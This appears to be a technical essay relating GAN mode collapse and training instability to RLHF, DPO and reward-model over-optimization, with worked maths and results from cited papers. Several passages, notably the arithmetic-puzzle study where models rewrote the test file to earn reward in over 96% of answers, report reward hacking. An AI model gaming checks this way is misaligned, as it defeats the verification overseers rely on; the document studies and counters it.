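GAN researchers designed many methods to bring a generator's output closer to its data. One of these methods might help a policy that has lost variety still present in its target, as in the task of choosing 1 or 2 at random. It can't help when the target itself gives one answer 98% of the probability, unless the developer also changes the target.

One option would be to treat the preferred answers in the dataset as the real data and train a discriminator to tell the policy's answers from them. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, and both answers in every pair are sampled from it. A quarter of the pairs contain A twice, a quarter contain B twice, and half contain one of each. If 60% of raters prefer A, then A is the preferred answer in 25% + 30% = 55% of pairs. A policy that matched the preferred answers would still express both opinions,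 giving A 55% of the time and B 45%.

The same method would do badly if B were simply a bad answer. If 90% of raters preferred A, A would make up only 70% of the preferred answers, so the policy would still give the bad answer in 30% of its replies. Standard RLHF at β = 0.1 would reduce that to about one reply in 3.5 billion.

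## Training against a fixed judge

In a GAN, the discriminator keeps learning while the generator trains, so an image that the generator makes too often soon starts to score badly. Standard RLHF freezes the reward model, which then gives an answer the same score however often the policy repeats it. Training against a fixed reward model pushes the policy towards a few high-scoring answers, much as in GAN mode collapse. It also pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, but how this relates to mode collapse is less clear.

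### Why the order of moves matters

GAN training is meant to solve min_G max_D V(D, G), where the discriminator D maximizes V and the generator G minimizes it. Because the maximum over D is taken for each G, the generator has to do well against a discriminator that has already adapted to its output. Only a generator that reproduces the data distribution can do this.

Swapping the order gives max_D min_G V(D, G). The generator now optimizes its output against a fixed discriminator, and it can change only one part of V, the average of log(1 − D(x)) over the images it makes. It minimizes that average by making only the image that D rates most likely to be real. Suppose D gives dogs 0.6, cats 0.5 and birds 0.4. An even mixture of the three gives an average of −0.71, while dogs alone give −0.92. These averages don't depend on what share of the real images show cats or birds.

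If the generator can represent any distribution, V ends up at −log 4 in either order. In the swapped game, the best discriminator returns ½ for every image, so a generator that makes only one image does as well against it as one that reproduces the data. Swapping the order therefore removes the reason to keep variety, and if the discriminator's output differs even slightly from ½, making a single image can become the best choice.

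Gradient descent on both networks at once doesn't clearly favour min max or max min. Researchers use it in the hope that it will behave like min max, but Goodfellow reports that it often behaves like max min, and he suggests this as a possible cause of mode collapse.

### Unrolling the discriminator

In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained an ordinary GAN on points from eight Gaussians arranged in a ring. The generator put nearly all its output on one Gaussian at a time and moved around the ring without ever settling.

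Their remedy, unrolling, takes the discriminator's response into account in advance. Before each generator update, the training code simulates K steps of discriminator learning and computes the generator's loss against the discriminator that results. Write θ_G for the generator's weights, θ_D^K for the discriminator's weights after the simulated steps, and f for the generator's loss. The gradient then has two terms:

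∂f/∂θ_G + (∂f/∂θ_D^K) · (dθ_D^K/dθ_G)

The left-hand term treats the discriminator as fixed, and on its own it pulls the generator towards a single point. The right-hand term measures how the discriminator would change if the generator did, which weakens that pull. Ordinary training leaves out the right-hand term, even when the discriminator takes many steps between generator updates.

With ten unrolled steps, the generator quickly spread over the ring and converged. Metz and colleagues then built images from three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many appeared in 25,600 samples:

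| Discriminator size, relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

This test used unusually small networks because a GAN of reasonable size covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was weakest.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, images from the unrolled and ordinary GANs looked equally good, but their coverage differed. For each of 1,280 training photographs, Metz and colleagues searched for the noise input whose generated image came closest to it. Of the four settings they compared, ten-step unrolling gave the closest match for 61% of photographs and ordinary training for less than 1%. The computation needed for each training step rises in proportion to the number of unrolled steps.

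### The frozen reward model

RLHF with a frozen reward model and no KL penalty maximizes Σ π(y)r(y), the average score of the policy's answers. This is the inner problem of the swapped game, and its solution is likewise to give the highest-scoring answer every time. The policy then stays on that answer, because nothing lowers the answer's score. Unrolling can't help, because a frozen reward model doesn't change when the policy does, which makes the extra term in the gradient zero.

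The KL penalty supplies some of the missing response. With the penalty included, an answer earns r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which falls as the answer becomes more common. If π* is the RLHF target distribution and Z its normalizing constant, the formula for the target gives

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = β log(π*(y)/π(y)) + β log Z

An optimal discriminator trained to tell samples of π* from the policy's own answers would have the raw score log(π*(y)/π(y)). The penalized reward is that score multiplied by β, plus a constant. KL-penalized RLHF therefore behaves like a GAN whose discriminator is always up to date, except that its "real data" come from the target distribution π*, which may itself have little variety.

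The penalty for making an answer more common than it was in the reference model depends on β. At β = 0.001, an answer that has become 100 times as common loses less than 0.005 points of reward.

### Winner-take-all learning

A policy can lose variety even when several answers share the top score. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the way expected reward weights each answer. Their model is a softmax over a short list of possible outcomes, with one adjustable score for each. Write p_i for the probability of outcome i, and a_i for its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If training follows the exact gradient of average reward, then

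d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Training reinforces an outcome only when the policy samples it, so the average reinforcement an outcome receives is its advantage multiplied by its probability. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one is reinforced more, which makes it even more common.

If three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.8 and the advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. Multiplying each advantage by its outcome's probability gives updates of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The log-ratio of the first outcome's probability to the second's therefore grows at a rate of 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, although their rewards are identical.

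This effect could explain why most runs of the "1 or 2" task ended on a single number, even though the target distribution contained both. It can occur without any error in the reward model or bad luck in sampling.

### Is the collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues go further and call collapse unavoidable, but their equation doesn't support everything they claim. They argue that the log-ratio grows at least linearly, so the ratio grows exponentially, and that this holds for equal rewards and regardless of KL penalties, entropy bonuses or the choice of algorithm.

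When the two correct outcomes have equal rewards, the right-hand side simplifies to (p_1 − p_2) times the probability of a wrong answer. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, and if every outcome were correct, there would be no drift at all. Solving the equations for the example gives this course, with time measured in units of the learning rate:

| Time | First correct outcome | Second correct outcome | Wrong outcome | Growth rate of log-ratio |
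|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.04 |
| 63 | 78% | 21% | 1% | 0.006 |
| 580 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.0008 |
| 5,300 | 96.5% | 3.5% | 0.01% | 0.0001 |

Sinha and colleagues are right that the second correct outcome vanishes in the limit of the idealized process. But each tenfold reduction in wrong answers takes about ten times as long as the one before, and a run that stopped at 99% accuracy would still produce the second outcome a fifth of the time. Real training can be faster or slower than this. GRPO normally divides the advantages in each group of samples by the spread of the group's rewards, which offsets part of the slowdown. Random sampling also changes the ratio between the two correct outcomes.

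The algorithm matters too. Natural policy gradient, an alternative to ordinary gradient ascent, removes the factor p_i from the update in this simple model, so the log-ratio changes at the rate r_i − r_j, which is zero for two equally good outcomes.

A KL penalty changes where training ends. The same equation applies with each reward replaced by its penalized version, and the pushes all reach zero only at the RLHF target. If the reference model is the example's starting policy, the target keeps the two correct outcomes at their original odds of 5 to 3, or 62.5% to 37.5% once wrong answers are almost gone. At the 78%, 21% and 1% in the table's second row, β = 0.1 gives the log-ratio a rate of change of −0.023, so the policy moves back towards the target. With β = 0.001, the rate is +0.005, almost the same as with no penalty.

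Collapse is therefore avoidable in principle at any positive β, but a very small β may not prevent it within a realistic training run. The problem here is that the policy moves away during training from a target that has the right variety, whereas in GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis a small β makes the target itself lopsided.

### Dividing rewards by frequency

To fix this, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the factor that favours common outcomes. In the three-outcome example, the pushes become 0, 0.4 and −0.4, so the less common correct outcome starts to catch up. Training ends when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, which here means an even split between the two correct outcomes.

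Their algorithm, IPS-GRPO (IPS stands for inverse probability scaling), estimates each outcome's probability by counting how often it appears in a group of samples. If a group of 16 contains 11 copies of one correct outcome, 4 of another and 1 wrong answer, the rewards become 1.45, 4 and 0. The two correct outcomes then contribute the same total reward. A floor on the estimated probability stops very rare outcomes from receiving enormous rewards.

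They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers, all known in advance. In one task, the model must find every causal diagram that fits a set of observations. In another, it must find every block structure that matches a view from above, and in a third, logical expressions that fit partial data. The model was Gemma-3 4B, and FlowRL is an earlier method designed to match a reward-based distribution. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained model recovered.

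| Method | Causal diagrams | Block structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, and recovery rate measures variety directly. The method needs tuning, since the 43.9% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and probability floor. The worst combination reached 17.6%, which is still slightly better than GRPO.

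A small grid experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. Two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early on, but later reached the first nearly 100% of the time. Using all 42 paths equally would have led to the first end point 83% of the time. IPS-GRPO continued to reach both end points at similar rates.

The method also helped a language model design drug molecules. On one task, it found 7,371 unique molecules above a reward threshold of 0.80, compared with 5,695 for an established method. At a threshold of 0.85, it found 1,580, compared with 418.

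All of these tasks have outcomes that software can recognize and count. In open-ended writing, sixteen sampled answers are almost always sixteen different strings. Each then has a frequency of 1/16, so dividing the rewards by frequency multiplies them all by 16 and leaves their relative sizes unchanged. A developer would first have to decide which answers count as the same.

Making probability proportional to reward also works best when rewards are simply 1 or 0. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones have 0.1 each, the best answer appears only 9% of the time. When rewards are learned from preferences, the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between them. Scores of 1 and 2 are therefore equivalent to scores of 11 and 12, but the first pair gives a split of 33% to 67% and the second gives 48% to 52%. For these reasons, IPS suits RLVR much better than RLHF.

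### How over-optimization was measured

So far we have assumed that the judge's scores are correct. But a learned reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained to maximize its scores will produce some outputs that it wrongly scores highly.

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

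They optimized both with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence from the original policy is usually computed as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold reward R:

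Best-of-n: R = d(c − k·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(c − k log d)

The constants c and k are positive and depend on the reward model and the method. The constant c sets the early gains, and k sets how soon errors overtake them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = c/(2k) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it in a new experiment up to n = 60,000.

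Larger reward models had a smaller k, so they tolerated more optimization. More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL.

At a given distance from the starting policy, runs with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold reward, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

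### Why true quality falls

Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any high score is then noise on average. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the best-scoring of 1,000 answers would be about 4.6 above average on the proxy but only about 2.3 above average in true quality. Choosing an answer with an even higher score would still improve quality on average.

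True quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the range where that was true. They attribute most of the decline to such failures, and the smaller gains along the way to ordinary noise.

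More recent work asks how far preference data can support optimization at all. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

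where p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. The data limit has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which are relevant to a new prompt, and the best of n normal draws is roughly σ√(2 log n) above average. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore justifies only about log 10, or 2.3 nats, of extra KL.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a reference model and did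 not train a policy, so the test left out the drift into unfamiliar text that reinforcement learning can cause.

### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows much the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods that use the same probability ratios in different losses. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and dispreferred answers, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

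For all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With weak KL control, many runs peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well, so the formula's fit doesn't show that the same process produced both curves.

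Rafailov and colleagues think the cause differs between RLHF and DPO. In RLHF, the policy finds answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, whereas in DPO the trouble comes from the same weakness in the loss that allows likelihood displacement. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two equal probability, and the dataset compares them twice, with each preferred once. The loss is then equally low whether the policy gives those two answers 50% each or gives them 1% each and puts the other 98% on the third, which nobody judged.

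They confirmed this in a small artificial task with a single preference pair, where all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. In summarization, however, win rate improved at first as the probability of preferred answers fell, and worsened only after a certain point.

The usual training statistics did not reveal that point. Within each model size, neither DPO loss nor implicit reward accuracy had a clear relationship with win rate. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

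### Making the reward model sturdier

If over-optimization comes from errors that a policy can find, developers can try to remove those errors before policy training begins. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) treat the policy as an adversary and train the reward model against simulated attacks. They swap words in answers or insert unrelated sentences, and add a penalty whenever the altered answer scores higher than the original. They also perturb the reward model's internal representation of the text in the direction that most increases its loss. Combining attacks protected reward models more broadly than any single attack, and reward models trained this way led to less reward hacking in RLHF.

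Tamber and colleagues also describe Adv-RM, a 2025 method that comes closer to a GAN. It trains one policy to find poor answers that get high scores, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data.

*HARVE* (2026) repairs an existing reward model without retraining it. It introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a version altered to exploit a known weakness. All eight reward models it tested failed badly on some kinds of exploit. A typical reward model computes its score as the inner product of an internal state and a fixed vector. The method uses a few pairs of good and altered answers to find directions in the internal state that are associated with exploits, then removes the part of the vector that lies along them. This improved robustness more than fine-tuning did.

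Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compress each answer into a representation that should keep only what predicts people's preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were outliers in that representation compared with answers from before reinforcement learning. They penalize outlying answers during training and use the share of answers that a statistical test flags as outliers as a warning measure. Neither method would detect an exploit that looked typical in the compressed representation.

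Another approach makes the judge respond to the policy, as in a GAN. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy to do well under whichever plausible reward function scores it lowest, and reports better worst-case performance than earlier methods. Suppose one plausible reward function gives answer A 1 point and answer B none, and another does the reverse. A policy that always chooses A earns nothing in the worst case, while one that chooses each answer half the time earns 0.5. Variety is safest here only because the judge might be wrong about which answer is better. If every plausible reward function favoured A, the policy would still give A every time.

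### Is over-optimization related to mode collapse?

A participant in an online discussion of Gao and colleagues' results argued that over-optimization and GAN mode collapse are largely unrelated. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the reward model in those experiments never learned from new samples.

Either failure can occur without the other, since a policy can repeat one excellent answer or give many different answers that the judge overrates. Gao and colleagues measured quality and distance from the starting policy, so their curves don't show whether variety rose or fell.

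Collapse onto a single answer and exploitation of errors in the score can both come from maximizing a score that doesn't change as the model does, so it is too strong to call them largely unrelated. The maximum of a fixed score is usually a single answer, and it is also a likely place to find an error in the score. A GAN's discriminator can counter both problems because its output depends on whether an image looks real and on how often the generator makes it.

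The objection is more persuasive about remedies. Updating the reward model on fresh comparisons during training can teach it that a new kind of answer is bad, and Gao and colleagues expect this to reduce over-optimization. But the reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't learn that a good answer has become too common. Adversarial training, vector editing and the penalty on outliers have the same limitation, because a policy that always gave one sensible, typical answer would pass all three. However accurate the reward model becomes, protecting variety requires a term that depends on how often the policy gives each answer, such as a sufficiently strong KL penalty or division by frequency.

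## When the judge learns too: oscillation and training breakdown

A discriminator that keeps learning can lower the score of an answer that has become too common, which a frozen reward model can't do. But each network's progress changes the problem the other is solving, so training may never settle. Ordinary RLHF and DPO have only one learner, and their runs break down for other reasons. Since 2025, however, several groups have added a second learner, and most have needed the stabilizing techniques that GAN researchers developed.

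### Two players circling the solution

The simplest game with this problem is V = xy. One player controls x and tries to lower V, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. If both follow their gradients in very small steps, then

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x

Starting at x = 1, y = 0, the players follow x = cos t, y = sin t, a circle around the equilibrium. They never get closer to it, because the rate of change of x² + y², their squared distance from it, is −2xy + 2xy = 0.

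With steps of a finite size η, the outcome depends on the update rule. If both players move at once, every step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so they spiral outwards. If they take turns, they stay on a slightly stretched loop. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which allows for the way the opponent is moving. These are the distances from the equilibrium for η = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1:

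| Update rule | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players at once | 1.64 |
| Taking turns | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 |

On the exact circle, the average position over a full lap is the equilibrium. Averaging over the whole run would therefore solve the game, even though the latest position (the last iterate) never reaches the equilibrium.

### A GAN with one parameter per network

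Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs Do Actually Converge?*, showed the same circling in an actual GAN, though a tiny one. Every real example is the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator gives an input x the raw score ψx. The GAN objective becomes

V = log ½ + log(1 − σ(ψθ))

and its gradients give the updates

dψ/dt = −θσ(ψθ) and dθ/dt = ψσ(ψθ)

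Again θ² + ψ² stays constant. When the generator reaches θ = 0, its output is perfect, but the discriminator's score still has a slope, which pushes the generator past 0. The discriminator then reverses its slope, but too late to stop the next overshoot.

One remedy, the R1 gradient penalty, lowers the discriminator's objective when its score is steep at real examples. Here it subtracts γψ²/2 from the objective, which adds −γψ to the discriminator's update. This term damps the oscillation, as friction damps a pendulum. Near the equilibrium, where σ is about ½, a penalty of γ = 0.1 halves the distance to equilibrium in 13.9 units of time, slightly more than one lap. Convergence is fastest at γ = 1. At γ = 10 the discriminator responds so weakly that halving the distance takes about 28 units. Mescheder and colleagues also proved that larger GANs trained with the penalty converge if they start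 close enough to an equilibrium, assuming the generator can match the data exactly.

### The price of stability in BigGAN

No generator of natural photographs matches its data exactly, and in that setting the penalty lowered image quality. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2019) introduced BigGAN, which produced far better images than earlier GANs, largely because of its scale. Making the training batches eight times as large raised the Inception score by 46%, but the runs then collapsed completely. The reported results come from checkpoints saved shortly before the collapse.

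Brock and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse in the largest singular values of each layer's weights, which measure how much the layer can stretch its input. In some generator layers, these values grew throughout training and exploded when it collapsed. Limiting these values did not prevent the collapse. Freezing the discriminator just before the collapse made the generator fail at once, while freezing the generator left the discriminator stable. They concluded that the instability came from the interaction between the two networks, not from either one alone.

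The R1 penalty stopped the collapses, but at its usual strength of 10 it also cut the Inception score by 45%. Even at 1, the weakest setting that prevented sudden collapse, the score fell by 20%. Brock and colleagues got better images by leaving out the penalty, letting the run collapse late in training and using a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

The one-parameter GAN suggests why the penalty hurt BigGAN's performance so much. In the one-parameter GAN, the discriminator should be flat at equilibrium, so penalizing steepness does no harm there. BigGAN's generator never reached equilibrium, so it still needed the discriminator's slope to improve its images.

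### How runs break down with one learner

RLHF and DPO runs can fail suddenly even when no opponent is learning alongside the policy. One common cause is stale samples. To save computation, developers usually sample a large batch of answers and make several updates from it, so after the first update the answers come from an outdated policy. PPO and GRPO compensate by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and by clipping extreme ratios.

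Small errors in these ratios add up over a long answer. If each token's log-ratio has an independent error of 0.05, the log-ratio of a 1,000-token answer has a typical error of 0.05 × √1000, or about 1.6, so the ratio itself is off by a factor of about 5 in either direction. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute irreversible collapses in GRPO runs to noisy token-level weights. The problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. In one model with 30 billion parameters, a single update changed about 10% of the subnetworks that processed the same answer. The paper's method gives the whole answer one weight, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and trained these models stably.

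DPO's samples are the stalest of all, because its pairs stay fixed throughout training.

Code can also estimate the KL penalty badly. Write ρ for π_ref(y)/π(y), the reference model's probability for a sampled answer divided by the policy's. The average of −log ρ over the policy's answers is the reverse KL, and subtracting it from the reward works as intended. Suppose a programmer instead adds −log ρ to the loss and differentiates it with the samples held fixed. The average gradient is then

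Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0

because probabilities always sum to 1. The penalty appears in the logs but does nothing on average to hold the policy back.

GRPO's usual formula, ρ − 1 − log ρ, has the same average value and is never negative. Differentiating it in the same way gives −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) on average, which is the gradient of the forward KL. This gradient estimate can also be very noisy. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.01% and the reference model gives it 10%, then ρ is 1,000, and the entire push comes from one sample in 10,000, which makes it enormous when it arrives. Tang and Munos (2025) warn against differentiating KL estimates this way in *On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL*.

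### What a KL penalty can't prevent

Even a correctly estimated penalty limits only how far the policy drifts from the reference model, and some harmful changes require very little drift. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested this on arithmetic puzzles where the model had to return a solution and an unchanged test file. The reward came from running the solution against the returned file, so the model could earn it by rewriting the test. With β at 0, 0.001 or 0.01, the model was cheating in more than 96% of its answers by the end of reinforcement learning.

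Such penalties are too weak to prevent cheating. Suppose the reference model rewrites the test in 2% of its answers. A policy that always rewrites it has a KL divergence of log 50, or 3.9 nats, from the reference. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.039 points, while the reward for cheating is 1 point. To keep cheating below 5% in the RLHF target on puzzles the model can't solve honestly, β would have to be about 1. Honest solutions earn the same reward as rigged tests, so a penalty that strong would limit gains in honest solutions just as much.

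Damani and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the penalty applies to individual tokens while cheating is a property of the whole answer. But the token penalties add up to the log-ratio of the whole answer, so the small size of the penalty seems a sufficient explanation. In their story-writing experiment, a stronger penalty kept the model's style closer to that of human writers but also reduced the gain in reward.

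A model can also lose variety despite a penalty. Wu, Brade and colleagues trained a model to play chords along with a live melody (*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, 2025). They started from a model trained on existing songs, then used reinforcement learning to reward chords that fitted the melody. The training included a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, yet the diversity score fell from 29.5 to 20.8 as the model repeated a few safe chords. They used only β = 0.001 in this comparison, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more variety.

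### Distillation with a discriminator

The clearest example of a return to training the judge alongside the model is in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above a student's answers to the same prompts, and used its score as the student's reward. The discriminator has the same design and Bradley–Terry loss as an RLHF reward model, but it trains on the student's latest answers throughout the run.

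If this discriminator is optimal, its score is log(p_teacher/p_student) plus a constant for each prompt. To see this, take two answers a and b, one from each model. The odds that a is the teacher's are p_teacher(a)p_student(b) to p_teacher(b)p_student(a), and the log of these odds is the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. A small step towards higher scores therefore reduces the reverse KL from student to teacher. This fits a toy experiment in which a student limited to a single-peaked distribution concentrated on the part of the teacher's distribution that it could reach. A learning discriminator doesn't guarantee variety when the student can't represent the teacher's whole distribution.

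A warm-up of one pass over the data did the most to stabilize training. During it, the student trained on the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood while the discriminator learned to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings for a 7-billion-parameter student on held-out chat prompts.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on the teacher's answers | 49.2 |
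| Discriminator, both networks warmed up | 50.8 |
| No warm-up for the student | 49.7 |
| No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 |
| Discriminator twice the student's size | 50.5 |

A stronger discriminator did not help, and training with one that had no warm-up of its own worked no better than plain imitation. In a separate test, Chi and colleagues froze a trained discriminator. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to get high scores from it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. A run in which the discriminator kept learning showed no such failure over thousands of steps.

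The learning discriminator did not fully control length, however. A 14-billion-parameter student slightly outscored its teacher, 52.1 to 51.7, but its answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with the teacher's 329. Chi and colleagues also chose checkpoints partly by whether the model's answers were an acceptable length, so they relied, like BigGAN's developers, on choosing a good point in the run.

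Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, used a similar game to prepare models that reason about images for ordinary RLVR. Their discriminator compares the policy's answers with demonstrations from Gemini 3 Flash, and scores the image description and the reasoning separately. They removed the KL penalty because it would have penalized the policy for moving away from the supervised model, whose faults they wanted to correct.

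That left the supervised warm start to provide most of the stability. With it, the gap between the discriminator's scores for demonstrations and for policy answers rose, fell and then levelled off, and it stayed level when the run was extended from 500 to 900 steps. After RLVR, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.8% without the adversarial stage. Without the warm start, the discriminator could easily tell demonstrations from policy answers, the policy drifted towards degenerate output, and the final average was 49.4%, below the untrained model's 59.7%.

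### Adding a discriminator to a task reward

A discriminator that only rewards imitation can't make a model much better than its examples, so Wu and colleagues combined a discriminator with the reward for matching the melody. The discriminator compares complete chord sequences from the policy with sequences from real songs. It adds −log(1 − D) to the reward, where D is its estimate of the probability that a sequence is real.

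They limited the discriminator's updates so that it wouldn't overpower the policy too quickly. During the first 200 steps, it updated once for every five policy updates. After that, it updated only when the average of its recent rewards was above 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the policy had to fool the discriminator before the discriminator was trained further. It updated only 67 times in 1,000 policy updates. They also used label smoothing, which replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values to discourage overconfidence.

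With the discriminator, diversity recovered from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the real songs. Harmony, the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord, rose slightly from 0.476 to 0.497. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave a similar gain. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony to 0.456 without adding variety. A discriminator that also received the melody did worse, perhaps because it could memorize particular pairs of melody and chords. In live sessions, twelve experienced musicians felt the model adapted faster and gave them more control than an earlier system trained without a discriminator.

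Damani and colleagues multiply the two rewards instead of adding them. An answer's reward is D if it passes the verifier and zero if it fails, so a wrong answer gets no reward for looking human. Their story-writing results show how this protects variety. Of the human stories, 10% had an ominous tone, but ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share to more than 50%. If a discriminator used only tone, its best estimate of the probability that a human wrote an ominous story would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. For any other story it would be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. An ominous story would then get about a quarter of the reward given to one with another tone, until the model's share of ominous stories returned to the human share.

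In the arithmetic puzzles, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, presumably because the discriminator learned that rewritten tests usually came from the model. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. This worked even though 10% of the demonstrations cheated. Adding the two rewards let cheating persist, since an answer could still receive the verifier's point after the discriminator had recognized it. On a bug-fixing task, the combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as those of human programmers. Ordinary RLVR reached a similar accuracy by rewriting whole programs.

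The main stabilizer here is limiting the discriminator's input. For stories, another model first summarizes features such as plot, style and tone, and the discriminator compares the summaries. When it compared the raw stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's answers swung between long and short. This resembles the one-parameter GAN, with θ as the gap between the model's average length and that of human writers and ψ as the discriminator's preference for longer text. Damani and colleagues say that engineering effort reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

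### A reward model trained against an opponent

The second learner can also be used to improve the judge. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a reward model that checks each step of a mathematical argument. An opposing generator is trained to alter correct steps so that they contain errors the reward model will miss. The generator gains a point for an undetected error, gets nothing for a detected one, and loses a point if the step is still correct. An automatic comparison with a reference solution determines whether the altered step is wrong.

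They use more stabilizers than the other groups. Both players have KL penalties and entropy bonuses and use the optimistic updates that solve the xy game. One player trains for five updates while the other stays fixed. The reward model also trains on errors from earlier versions of the generator, so it can still detect them. To test these choices, they measured the average accuracy of a 20-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks, with the reward model guiding it.

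| Training of the reward model | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.2% |
| No entropy bonus | 80.9% |
| No optimistic updates | 79.2% |
| Neither | 78.4% |

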